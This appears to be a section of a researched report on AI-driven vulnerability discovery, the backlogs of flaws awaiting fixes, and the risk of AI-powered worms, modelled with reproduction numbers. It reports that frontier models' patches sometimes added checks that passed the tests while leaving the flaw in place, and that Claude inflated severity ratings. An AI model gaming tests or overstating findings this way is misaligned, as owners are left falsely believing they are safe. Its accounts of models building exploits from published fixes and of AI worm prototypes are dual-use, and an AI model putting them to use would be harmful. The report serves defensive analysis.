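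Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give the makers of important software a head start over attackers. About 50 partners received access to Mythos Preview, and within a month most had found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software and publishes a running count of the results on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The table compares the dashboard's November count with figures from May. Some of the May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which copied them from the first version of the dashboard.

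| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Most findings have not got past the second step, confirmation. Six outside security firms reproduce the findings for Anthropic, judge how serious they are and write reports for the maintainers. By November they had reviewed 6,376 findings, about 17 per cent of the total, and judged 94 per cent of those real. Anthropic calls this human review the "rate limiting step".

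Only 1,862 of the roughly 6,000 confirmed findings had reached maintainers by this route. Some of the others are duplicates or had already been reported, but Anthropic says many are real flaws that it has lacked the capacity to report. Users remain exposed to those flaws even though a frontier model has found them.

Other people may find the same flaws in the meantime. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, identified 18 that had a fix before Anthropic reported them. An attacker could also find a flaw while it waits in the queue.

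### What happens to the reports

Anthropic has responded by letting maintainers do more of the checking. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes free, regular scans for projects that ask for them. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the company had by then also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted to receive everything.

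Unverified reports can waste a lot of maintainers' time. Of the first 34 reports from Anthropic's November batch that curl's maintainers assessed or published, they rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities. This is much worse than the outside firms' figure of 94 per cent would suggest, but that figure covers only findings the firms reviewed, and it counts a bug as real even if maintainers already knew about it or don't intend to fix it.

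The models also exaggerate how serious flaws are. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of findings as high-severity or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent of the same findings. Maintainers who cannot trust the models' ratings have to read more reports before they know which flaw to fix first.

Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, reports that since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports. This saves the maintainers work, but it lets attackers read about these flaws before anyone has written a fix.

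Anthropic and its critics disagree about how many of the reported flaws now have fixes. In November, Garrity's follow-up for VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), put the number at 217. Poireault adds that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 flaws to maintainers. Both numbers come from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings and their status.

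According to KIberblick, the 217 are the findings that the ledger marks as "fixed", whereas the 629 on Anthropic's own dashboard include every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger figure is the better measure of repairs.

The trend also depends on which figure is used. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes in the ledger between September and November and considered the numbers damning. But the dashboard total, which was 421 in Garrity's September article, had risen by 208 by November.

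VulnCheck also noted that duplicates had jumped from 2 to more than 1,600, and took this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. By that definition, the jump means that Anthropic had counted many flaws more than once, and is little evidence of what outsiders had found.

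Even on the more generous count, repairs are falling behind reports. Between May and November, the share of reported flaws with a known fix doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without a fix tripled. Maintainers received roughly 149 reports a week and fixed about 23. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if no more reports arrived. The actual time could be much shorter, since many of the reports were recent and maintainers will reject some of them.

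Better checking might help. KIberblick runs its own small AI-assisted search, and says it confirms each finding before contacting the maintainers and gives them a reproducible demonstration. It reports that 80 per cent of its 120 findings now have fixes. The sample is small and the figures are self-reported, but they suggest that maintainers can act quickly on a modest number of reliable reports.

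The ledger also omits much of what Glasswing may have achieved, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own products without recording the fixes there. On the other hand, the fixes it does list are available but, Anthropic warns, may not be widely installed.

### Fixes written by AI

In May, maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw Mythos Preview had found. Companies that used AI on their own code moved faster. Claude Security, an Anthropic product that searches a company's code for flaws and can propose fixes, helped customers repair more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had fixed 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the fact that companies can change their own code directly, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

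The count of 2,100 does not show how good the fixes were. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet for the password-manager company 1Password, tested how well ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could repair six serious, complicated flaws under a range of conditions. A repair counted as a success only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and introduced no errors in the program's behaviour.

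Both models had low success rates. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Some repairs also changed the program's behaviour in subtle ways. Mierczuk and colleagues concluded that highly automated repair was more likely to cause such problems or hide the original flaw than to fix it.

That conclusion may be too pessimistic for ordinary flaws, because the researchers chose difficult ones and sometimes gave the models incomplete or incorrect information. The results still weaken the LessWrong reply, which assumes that frontier models will fix the flaws that other models' attacks expose. If an incomplete fix passes its tests, the owner may believe a machine is safe when a worm can still get in.

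### From release to installation

Microsoft released fixes for more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Its previous record for an entire year was 1,261, in 2020. Before June, it averaged about 100 fixes a month (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Microsoft credits language models with finding so many flaws.

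These figures are good evidence that a large company can speed up discovery, repair and release together. They don't show how many flaws remain, because a company could have a record month whether it was near the end of its backlog or had barely started. A later fall in the number would be encouraging only if Microsoft were still searching just as hard. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* points out that a dip in published flaws often means people were on holiday or ill.

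A released fix then has to reach individual machines, which takes several more steps for some software. Mythos Preview found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, encryption software used in billions of devices. The maintainers fixed it, but the manufacturer of each affected device still has to include the new version in an update, and somebody has to install that update.

Companies often test fixes before installing them, in case one stops other software from working. This was manageable with 100 fixes a month but is much harder with 1,400. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install fixes for flaws that Mythos had found. It also describes outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies in a single week of November, and cites reporting that suggests rushed fixes caused them. If that is right, companies have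 good reason to test fixes first, although they stay exposed until the fixes are installed.

Some owners wait far longer to install a fix. In one week of September 2026, decoy machines recorded attempts to exploit flaws published as long ago as 2017, according to the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks attacks. Attackers presumably keep trying these flaws because some machines still have them.

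AI could eventually help with installation too. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* describes automatic repair of running software as a particularly transformative possibility. Claude Security instead changes a program's source code, so users may still have to install a new version. A system that wrote and installed fixes without human checks would remove most of the delay, but it would also put the errors that Mierczuk and colleagues found straight onto working machines.

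Correct configuration is the step with the least public data, because companies don't announce changes such as replacing a weak password. Frontier models can find unsafe settings, as they did on AISI's own platform, but each organisation must decide which ones it can change without disrupting people's work. Anthropic advises organisations to use safer default settings, require a second proof of identity at login and keep thorough logs, since these measures help even when a fix arrives late.

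### How publishing a flaw helps both sides

Users need to hear about a fix in order to install it, but the same announcement shows attackers where to look. Attackers can also compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers think attackers may now find it easier to have AI analyse fixes and public notices than to discover zero-days.

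Attackers can exploit a flaw within hours of its publication. The security company Sysdig saw this happen to one flaw within ten hours. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes a similar case involving OpenEMR, which an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. VulnCheck set up deliberately vulnerable copies in seven countries as decoys. Attackers began exploiting five new flaws within 24 hours of their receiving public catalogue numbers, and the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses over the next 23 days.

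Baines does not establish whether AI helped the attackers. Someone also had to be looking for these particular systems, so a fast attack on one product does not mean that attackers exploit every new flaw within a day.

Publication matters even more for small models, which seem to be much better at using known flaws than at writing new attacks. While only a frontier model's operator and the maintainers know about a flaw, a small-model worm would have to find it on its own. Once a notice is public, the worm can read it, as the Toronto prototype did. Announcing a fix therefore makes the machines that install it safer but makes the others easier to attack.

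The software industry tries to limit this effect by waiting to publish the details of a flaw. By convention, researchers publish them 90 days after discovery or, if a fix appears sooner, about 45 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. But in open-source software, the change to the code is usually visible as soon as the maintainers make it, so the 45-day delay will protect users less as AI gets better at working out a flaw from its fix.

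### What the totals for 2026 measure

By 13 November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count was slightly lower, but both were more than twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the discoveries to AI-assisted searching. A June forecast, reported in a Help Net Security headline, was about 66,000 for the full year.

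A higher total means that people found and recorded more flaws, but it does not show whether software became more or less secure. The flaws were there before anyone recorded them, and a published flaw may still be present on most machines. Some of the rise has nothing to do with AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions the clearing of old backlogs and the growing amount of software, and the Zero Day Clock notes that more organisations can now issue catalogue numbers.

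VulnCheck also reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has remained at about 1.4 per cent. At a constant share, doubling the number of flaws also doubles the number exploited, which on the totals above would have risen from roughly 670 to 1,400.

Other counts show smaller increases. Cisco's security researchers found that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37 per cent over a year, while the number of published flaws rose 105 per cent. Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Such lists include only attacks that somebody noticed and recorded. The government's list contained none of the eight health-record flaws that attackers used against VulnCheck's decoys.

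The Zero Day Clock avoids dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number published, because changes in who can issue catalogue numbers affect only the published count. Another weakness of this ratio as evidence about worms is that it reflects the flaws today's attackers considered worth the effort, while a worm running on stolen computers could try many of the others.

Attackers have so far exploited few of the flaws that AI found. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 published flaws and knows of attacks on two of them, or 0.45 per cent. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the figure for all AI-discovered flaws was about 1 per cent in July. Garrity takes the low rate as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger.

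It could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time, or that attackers had not yet exploited them. In Google's analysis, flaws found by AI were more likely than others to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely (Kovacs, 2026, *Google*), which gives some reason to doubt that AI finds mostly harmless flaws.

Cisco's researchers expect the surge in published flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. That would fit the reply's forecast that repeated searching eventually leaves attackers little to find. But it would not show that a worm had run out of targets, because many machines could still lack the fixes.

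### Who can use the strongest defensive models

The reply assumes that defenders will have better models than worms do, and access rules help make this true. In May, Anthropic said it had not released Mythos-class models to the public because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that Anthropic expanded Glasswing beyond the original 50 or so partners in June. At some point, Anthropic gave access to another 150 organisations.

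Anthropic had a programme, separate from Glasswing, that let verified security professionals use its models without some of the usual restrictions. In October the company merged the two to create three levels of access, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. OpenAI has a similar programme, which Mierczuk and colleagues used for their tests.

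Giving priority to the makers of widely used software helps many users at once, but it does less for a clinic or small company, which may have unsafe settings that no software maker can see. Such organisations could use publicly available models, which Anthropic says can already find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. They would still need someone with the time and knowledge to act on the results.

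Restrictions also lose their value as other developers catch up. In May, Anthropic expected many companies to soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. Defenders' lead helps only to the extent that they install fixes before then.

### Testing systems before and after repair

The most direct test of the reply's argument would have a frontier model attack a system and fix the flaws it found, then have a small model attack the repaired system. The closest public cases are each missing part of this sequence.

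Mozilla searched Firefox with Opus 4.6 first, then with the stronger Mythos Preview, which found 271 flaws, more than ten times as many. The effort spent on each search may have differed. The result shows that a browser already searched with one strong model can still contain hundreds of flaws that a stronger one can find. It does not show whether Opus 4.6 could have found any more flaws after Mozilla fixed those 271.

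The order of the searches in curl was closer to the one that matters for this question, because AISLE's search succeeded after Mythos had reported no further flaws. But AISLE was searching source code rather than breaking into a machine, and its unnamed model may not have been small.

The network exercises run by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues involved break-ins, and a defending Opus 4.6 sometimes completely stopped an attacker of equal ability. But the defender remained active throughout, so the exercises do not show how well repairs alone would work. They also do not show how much protection hardening adds against a capable small model, because the small model tested as an attacker failed even on undefended networks.

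## How a worm spreads when machines are unevenly defended

Even if repeated repair made the best-defended systems immune to small models, worms could still spread among other machines. Their spread would depend on how many vulnerable machines each copy could reach before somebody removed it. Predicting that requires looking at the whole population of machines, not only the best defended.

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number to judge whether a disease will spread or die out. For a worm, it is the average number of new machines that one infected machine infects before it is cleaned. The outbreak grows if this number is above 1 and shrinks until it dies out if the number stays below 1. *Bending the Curve* (Flowerday, Lipskiy and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to ransomware, which locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment. It advises security teams to aim for a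 number below 1, and to use it as a rough guide to whether an outbreak is growing rather than as a precise forecast.

For an AI worm, the number is the product of three quantities:

reproduction number = machines reached before removal × share of them that can be exploited × chance of a successful copy

A machine is reached if the worm attacks it, and exploitable if it has a weakness that the worm's model can use. The last term is the chance that an attack on an exploitable machine ends with a new copy of the worm running there.

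### A worked example

Suppose each copy of the worm reaches 20 machines before it is removed and has a 40 per cent chance of copying itself to each exploitable machine it reaches. These numbers are illustrative, although 40 per cent is not far from the Toronto worm's success rate of 32 per cent per attempt on machines that all had a weakness. The reproduction number is then 8 (20 × 0.4) multiplied by the share of machines that are exploitable, so the worm dies out if that share is below 12.5 per cent.

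| Illustrative network | Exploitable share of machines reached | Reproduction number | If removal takes half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine hardened | 100% | 8 | 4 |
| Break-even point | 12.5% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 90% hardened, the rest evenly scattered | 10% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 90% hardened, the rest grouped together | 50% | 4 | 2 |

The last two networks have the same number of hardened machines, but the worm dies out in one and spreads in the other. In a network of 1,000 machines, for example, 800 might belong to careful organisations that have hardened all of them, and 200 to careless organisations that have hardened only half, so that 90 per cent are hardened overall. But a copy of the worm inside a careless organisation mostly reaches that organisation's other machines, half of which are exploitable. Even if half of the machines it reached were in careful organisations, where it always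 failed, its reproduction number would still be 2.

Such an outbreak stays within the careless group and slows as it runs out of targets. With a starting number of 4, the outbreak would begin to shrink once the worm had infected three-quarters of the group's exploitable machines. In the standard epidemic model, so many copies would be active by then that about 98 per cent of those machines would eventually be infected. The 800 machines in careful organisations would be untouched, and their owners might reasonably conclude that hardening had worked.

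A worm can still do harm when its reproduction number is below 1. At 0.8, each initial infection leads to five infected machines on average, including the first (1 ÷ (1 − 0.8)). An attacker who started with 1,000 machines would end up with about 5,000.

In *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models*, Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022) fitted a model to 15 recorded WannaCry outbreaks in test networks. They first assumed that every machine can contact every other. They considered this reasonable within one local network, where an infected machine can scan all its neighbours. They then let each machine contact only certain others. In that case, whether the worm spreads depends on the pattern of connections as well as on the rates of infection and removal, so a defender can stop an outbreak by cutting or protecting well-chosen links.

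Some machines and accounts matter far more than others in a worm's spread. Flowerday and colleagues point to the systems that check logins or distribute software across an organisation, and note that one administrator's account can act like a highly infectious patient. An average over all machines hides these differences. A company could harden 99 per cent of its computers and still lose most of them if the remaining 1 per cent included the server that manages the rest.

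Time to removal may be the easiest term to change. The Toronto worm had roughly ten active copies on average, which made about nine attempts a day in total, or about one each. At that pace, a copy would need nearly three weeks to attack 20 machines. If defenders removed each copy after ten days, it would attack about ten machines, and the break-even share would rise from 12.5 to 25 per cent. The experiment cannot yield a reproduction number because nobody removed the worm.

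### WannaCry, NotPetya and Mirai

WannaCry is the standard example of a worm that spread after a fix existed. According to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), Microsoft released the fix on 14 March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published an attack tool for the flaw on 14 April. The group had stolen the tool from the US National Security Agency. WannaCry struck on 12 May, 59 days after the fix, and infected about 230,000 machines in roughly seven hours. The number of infections doubled about every 1.2 hours.

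The worm slowed because a researcher registered a web address that turned out to work as an off switch. It still had plenty of targets left. Up to 400 million computers ran the affected versions of Windows, although many of their owners had installed the fix by then.

General hardening should stop a slow AI worm, like the one in the example, much sooner than a conventional worm. WannaCry needed little time for each target, so every copy could try a huge number of machines. If each copy of a conventional worm tries 10,000 machines and succeeds on 90 per cent of the exploitable ones, the worm will spread as long as more than one machine in 9,000 is exploitable. The AI worm in the example needs more than one in eight. But the AI worm can use many different weaknesses, so no single fix reduces the exploitable share by much.

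NotPetya, released on 27 June 2017, showed that a neglected machine can endanger well-maintained ones. It used leaked tools to enter unpatched computers, collected passwords from their memory, and used those passwords to log in to patched ones. Hardening a machine against software flaws does not help much when its administrator's password can be stolen from another machine on the network.

From August 2016, the Mirai worm spread without needing a software flaw, by trying a short list of factory-set usernames and passwords on security cameras, video recorders and home routers. At its peak it controlled about 600,000 devices. On 21 October, attackers used infected devices to flood a company called Dyn with traffic. Dyn helped browsers find websites, so many people lost access to Twitter, Netflix and other large services for hours.

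Restarting a device removed Mirai from its memory, but the device could be reinfected within minutes if the owner kept the old password. Chernikova and colleagues assume that a cleaned machine cannot catch the same worm again. That assumption fits an office computer that receives the fix during the clean-up, but not a camera that has only been restarted.

The longer history of worms supports the view that stronger defences will win. Halstead and Righetti examined a list of 17 major worms released between 1998 and 2023. Individual hackers seem to have written many of those released before 2005, and some of these worms infected millions of machines. Email providers then began filtering out malicious messages, and after Microsoft changed the default update settings of Windows XP in 2004, the share of users with current fixes rose from 5 to 90 per cent. The only worms on the list after 2009 are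 WannaCry and NotPetya, which both relied on stolen government tools.

The list's damage figures are unreliable, but Halstead and Righetti consider the decline real. It happened because defenders protected enough of the common machines that amateurs could no longer start large outbreaks, even though some machines remained insecure.

### How many machines remain neglected

Halstead and Righetti found no comprehensive recent data on how quickly people install fixes. A study covering 2008 to 2014 suggests that half of users took around 100 days to install one. Microsoft has since reported that 80 to 90 per cent of Windows machines have a given fix after a month. When attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, owners fixed more than 92 per cent of the servers within 23 days. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that fixes for widely used software now reach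 90 per cent of machines within two weeks to three months.

In the worked example, 92 per cent coverage would give a reproduction number of 0.64 if the unfixed servers were evenly scattered. But that figure is for one set of flaws, and an AI worm can try many. Suppose every machine runs ten programs that recently needed a fix, and each fix has reached 95 per cent of machines. A worm that uses only one of the flaws can break into 5 per cent of machines. If the missing fixes are randomly distributed, 40 per cent of machines lack at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a worm that could use all ten flaws would have a reproduction number well above 1.

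Missing fixes are probably not spread randomly across machines, because an owner who neglects one update is likely to neglect others. If the same 5 per cent of machines lacked all ten fixes, the exploitable share would stay at 5 per cent. But those machines would tend to belong to the same organisations, and such clusters let a worm spread even when the average figures are good. A small model would also fail to use some of the ten flaws, so 40 per cent is an upper limit for this example.

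Figures for Windows and Exchange are a poor guide to household devices. Many cheap ones receive no updates after they are sold, and their owners seldom know when an update exists. With two million devices in the Kimwolf network, the problem Mirai exposed seems to have grown. Such devices usually sit behind separate home routers, which limits how many other devices each can reach, but Mirai and Kimwolf still spread widely.

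The most pessimistic estimate for companies in the dispute comes from a security practitioner who commented under the LessWrong reply. The commenter estimates that at least two in three companies could not hold out for more than a few weeks against a targeted attack by a medium-skilled attacker, such as a ransomware group with a few thousand to spend. The commenter bases this on work with manufacturers, public services and hospitals, and ranks hospitals among the worst.

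The commenter's customers often call during or just after an attack, so they are not a fair sample. The commenter says the estimate already allows for this, but gives no data to check it. The estimate also concerns human attackers who choose a victim and persist for weeks, so it cannot be used as the share a worm could exploit. The comment is useful as a first-hand account of neglected networks. The commenter thought the weaknesses planted in the Toronto network were easy to exploit and unusually numerous, but not unheard of in working systems.

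The same commenter worries more about computers still running Windows XP, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2014, than about flaws that Mythos might discover. The commenter adds that simple free tools already find the worst problems in company networks, but IT departments rarely run them. If that is typical, a better defensive model would not help these companies much, because they aren't using the tools already available.

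### GovAI's risk model

Halstead and Righetti work at GovAI, which researches how to govern AI. They mainly wanted to estimate the economic damage that AI-assisted worms might do. They model worms that a person writes with AI's help and that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. These worms carry no AI and cannot change their own code after release.

They argue that the hardest part of making a worm is developing an "elite exploit", an attack that needs no action by the victim, gives the attacker at least administrator-level remote control, and works on software used by more than 10 million systems. WannaCry and NotPetya appeared within about ten weeks of the leak that made such exploits public, which is good evidence for the argument, though it comes from a single leak.

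The model sorts attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies the chance that its members could launch a damaging worm by the chance that at least one of them would be willing to do so within a year. It then combines the results into the chance of at least one attack from any class. If one class had a 10 per cent chance of attacking and another had a 20 per cent chance, the combined chance would be 28 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). Multiplying the combined chance by the cost of an attack gives the expected damage. Halstead and Righetti use about $150 billion as a rough upper bound for that cost.

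They calculate this once for a world with no further progress in AI, and again for one in which a freely downloadable model without safeguards lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months. The difference in expected damage from the first major worm is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

They also directly asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) how likely a worm would be to cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 if AI had this ability. The median expert said 41 per cent, about 3.5 times the figure without it. The median superforecaster said 15 per cent, about three times the figure without it.

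Halstead and Righetti present all of these as order-of-magnitude estimates. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, including just four experts in the second. The researchers chose experts they could easily reach, some of whom had commented on drafts. Respondents also disagreed widely. The median expert put the chance that at least one experienced criminal or terrorist team would be willing to release such a worm in a given year at 60 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 90 per cent and the researchers themselves at 4 per cent.

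Respondents expected all such worms together to cause $10 billion to $15 billion in damage a year, even without better AI. Halstead and Righetti find this implausible because the record since 2009 suggests about $1 billion a year. The respondents' view that AI would multiply the risk is therefore more useful than their dollar figures.

The model treats each class as entirely capable or entirely incapable, which may lower its own estimate, because in the scenario a quarter of moderately skilled hackers are capable. If there are at least 10,000 such hackers, as the survey suggests, at least 2,500 would be capable, and only one would need to be willing.

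The survey also predates Mythos. The median respondents expected AI to reach the threshold between 2029 and 2032, and Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative.

The harm from small-model worms could be higher or lower than these estimates. A small model is unlikely to write an elite exploit, given how badly much larger models did in *ExploitGym*. But Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a worm might do comparable damage by combining weaker exploits or by changing its code as it spreads. They leave such worms out of their estimates and warn that AI may make them possible before it makes elite exploits easy.

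### Whether stolen computing power tips the balance

Derelict calls the contest unfair because worms steal their computing power while defenders pay for theirs. Guan and colleagues also describe a "destabilizing economic asymmetry". They acknowledge that conventional worms already spread at almost no cost per machine, but those worms repeat one attack. Tailoring an attack to each target used to require skilled people, which was expensive. An AI worm tailors its attacks and still spreads at almost no cost per machine.

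Free computing power can raise the worm's reproduction number by letting each copy attack more machines and retry after failures. But the extra attempts may also lead defenders to remove the copy sooner, which would lower the number.

How much computing power a worm can steal also depends on how well it spreads. A worm with a reproduction number above 1 gains machines and can use them to attempt more break-ins, while a worm below 1 loses machines faster than it captures them, so its computing power shrinks. Stealing computing power therefore helps a spreading worm far more than one that is dying out.

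Some defenders can also fix software much more easily than others. Microsoft can repair hundreds of millions of computers with one fix, but a clinic may have to test that fix with its medical equipment, or replace a scanner that works only with an old version of Windows. Derelict's objection is therefore strong when each owner has to do the work, but weak when one company can repair everyone's software.

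The LessWrong reply answers, by comparison with efficient markets, that whatever defenders leave unprotected will be of little value. That may well be true of its value as computing power.

But the harm done by losing a computer has almost nothing to do with its rental price. A doctor's surgery may be unable to see patients safely without its desktop computers, even though nobody would pay much to run AI models on them.

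### What a worm can do to hospitals

The best-documented test is WannaCry's effect on the National Health Service in England, described in *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for the UK Parliament. The office found that the worm affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and locked 34 of them out of devices. The other 46 were not classed as infected but reported disruption, in many cases because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. The worm also infected 603 other organisations, including 595 general practices.

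NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the true total was over 19,000, including operations. Five hospital trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. Nobody recorded how many patients they sent away, or how many appointments general practices cancelled. The government did not know what the disruption had cost. Halstead and Righetti cite later estimates ranging from £5.9 million to £92 million.

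These machines had almost no market value as computing power, yet infecting them caused considerable harm. The harm was still limited, as 20 of the 25 infected acute trusts, which run general hospitals, kept treating urgent and emergency patients throughout the weekend, and only two hospitals were still diverting patients four days after the attack. A researcher helped limit the harm by activating the worm's off switch on the first evening. NotPetya had no such switch, and it encrypted almost every Windows computer in one group of Ukrainian hospitals, with no workable way to recover them.

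An AI worm like the Toronto prototype would probably take days or weeks to spread through a health service, not hours, which would give staff more time to disconnect machines. Windows has also improved, and Microsoft knew of no Windows 10 computers infected by WannaCry. However, an AI worm could look for other ways in after a hospital fixed one flaw, and defenders could not count on finding an off switch. These cases are consistent with the reply's main conclusion that such worms are very unlikely to threaten humanity's survival, but they are much harder to reconcile with the idea that only unimportant machines would remain vulnerable.

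Better tools for finding flaws would not have prevented the damage in England. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had told organisations to install the relevant fix in March and April 2017. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the fix was available. According to the National Audit Office, organisations could have kept the worm out even without the fix by managing the firewalls between their networks and the internet. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts. None passed, and NHS Digital had no power to make them fix the problems.

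## Whether small models catch up before fixes arrive

WannaCry's victims had almost two months to install a fix before the worm struck. Owners might have longer before an AI worm strikes, because a frontier model can find some flaws well before small models can. How much that head start helps depends on two delays. The capability lag, *L*, is the number of months by which small models trail the frontier at finding and exploiting flaws. The patch delay, *D*, is the number of months from when a flaw is discovered to when its fix is installed on a given machine.

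Suppose a frontier model finds a flaw today. Small models reach the same level of skill in *L* months, and a machine with the flaw gets the fix in *D* months. The fix arrives in time only if *D* is shorter than *L*. Otherwise, small models have *D* − *L* months to break in.

A cloud provider runs its own servers and can update them all together, so its patch delay might be one month. If small models are 12 months behind frontier models, the fix arrives 11 months before they could find the flaw. For a TV box that never receives updates, a longer lag only delays when small models can break in.

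| Illustrative machine | Patch delay | Small models 12 months behind | Small models 5 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | 1 month | Safe, with 11 months to spare | Safe, with 4 months to spare |
| Slowly updated company server | 8 months | Safe, with 4 months to spare | Exposed for 3 months |
| Device that never receives updates | Endless | Exposed from month 12 onwards | Exposed from month 5 onwards |

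Shortening small models' lag from 12 months to five changes the outcome only for the company server, because the cloud service is safe and the neglected device unsafe with either lag. The speed at which small models improve therefore matters most for machines whose owners install fixes late.

### What the comparison leaves out

The comparison assumes that small models have to discover each flaw themselves. Once somebody publishes the flaw, they don't, and the lag in discovery no longer protects anyone. Suppose small models find flaws 12 months after frontier models do. The maintainers of a program release a fix and a public notice two months after a frontier model finds a flaw, and a company installs the fix three months later. A small model that can use the notice threatens the company's machines for those three months, even though the company installs the fix seven months before small models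 would have found the flaw themselves. A cloud provider can avoid this by fixing its own servers before it tells anybody about the flaw.

Large models can already work out an attack from the fix alone. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security fixes for Firefox, and the model built working attacks from eight of them. It also built eight attacks from 21 fixes to the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public. Those attacks gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's publicly available models also built attacks, though fewer, when the company turned off their safeguards.

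The ability has since reached open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The model used Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The Toronto worm's much smaller model also exploited newly published flaws, but it had written instructions, which are easier to use than a code change alone.

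Another simplification is that both delays start at the same moment. In practice, a frontier model may be available for months before anyone uses it to search a particular program. If the developers of an obscure program start searching nine months after the model's release, and a fix takes another four months to reach users, the patch delay is only four months, but small models with a 12-month lag would still catch up a month before the fix arrived.

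New code may contain flaws that today's small models can already find. The lag for those flaws is zero, so developers would have to find and fix them before release. The comparison also assumes that fixes work and that small models will eventually find the same flaws as frontier models, rather than ones the frontier models missed.

### How far large open-weight models trail the frontier

Most estimates of the lag are for large open-weight models, which a worm could not install on an ordinary machine. Small models should usually be further behind, so these estimates are best read as a minimum for their lag.

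AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models, whose makers do not release the parameters. On 70 short tasks that test individual hacking skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. It did less well on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, where it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI estimates that this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Overall, AISI estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

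The longer figure is more relevant to worms, which must complete long sequences of steps. AISI treats this figure as weaker evidence because the institute has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly overstated their lag.

Other estimates of the lag in hacking are similar. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models. The Decoder reports that a Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks found a lag of about 5.7 months for open models.

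The lag in general ability may be shorter. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models in the first part of 2026. But the measured lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Models may have seen the public questions, or very similar ones, during training.

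Mythos Preview could have widened the gap. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend. AISI warned that its own estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

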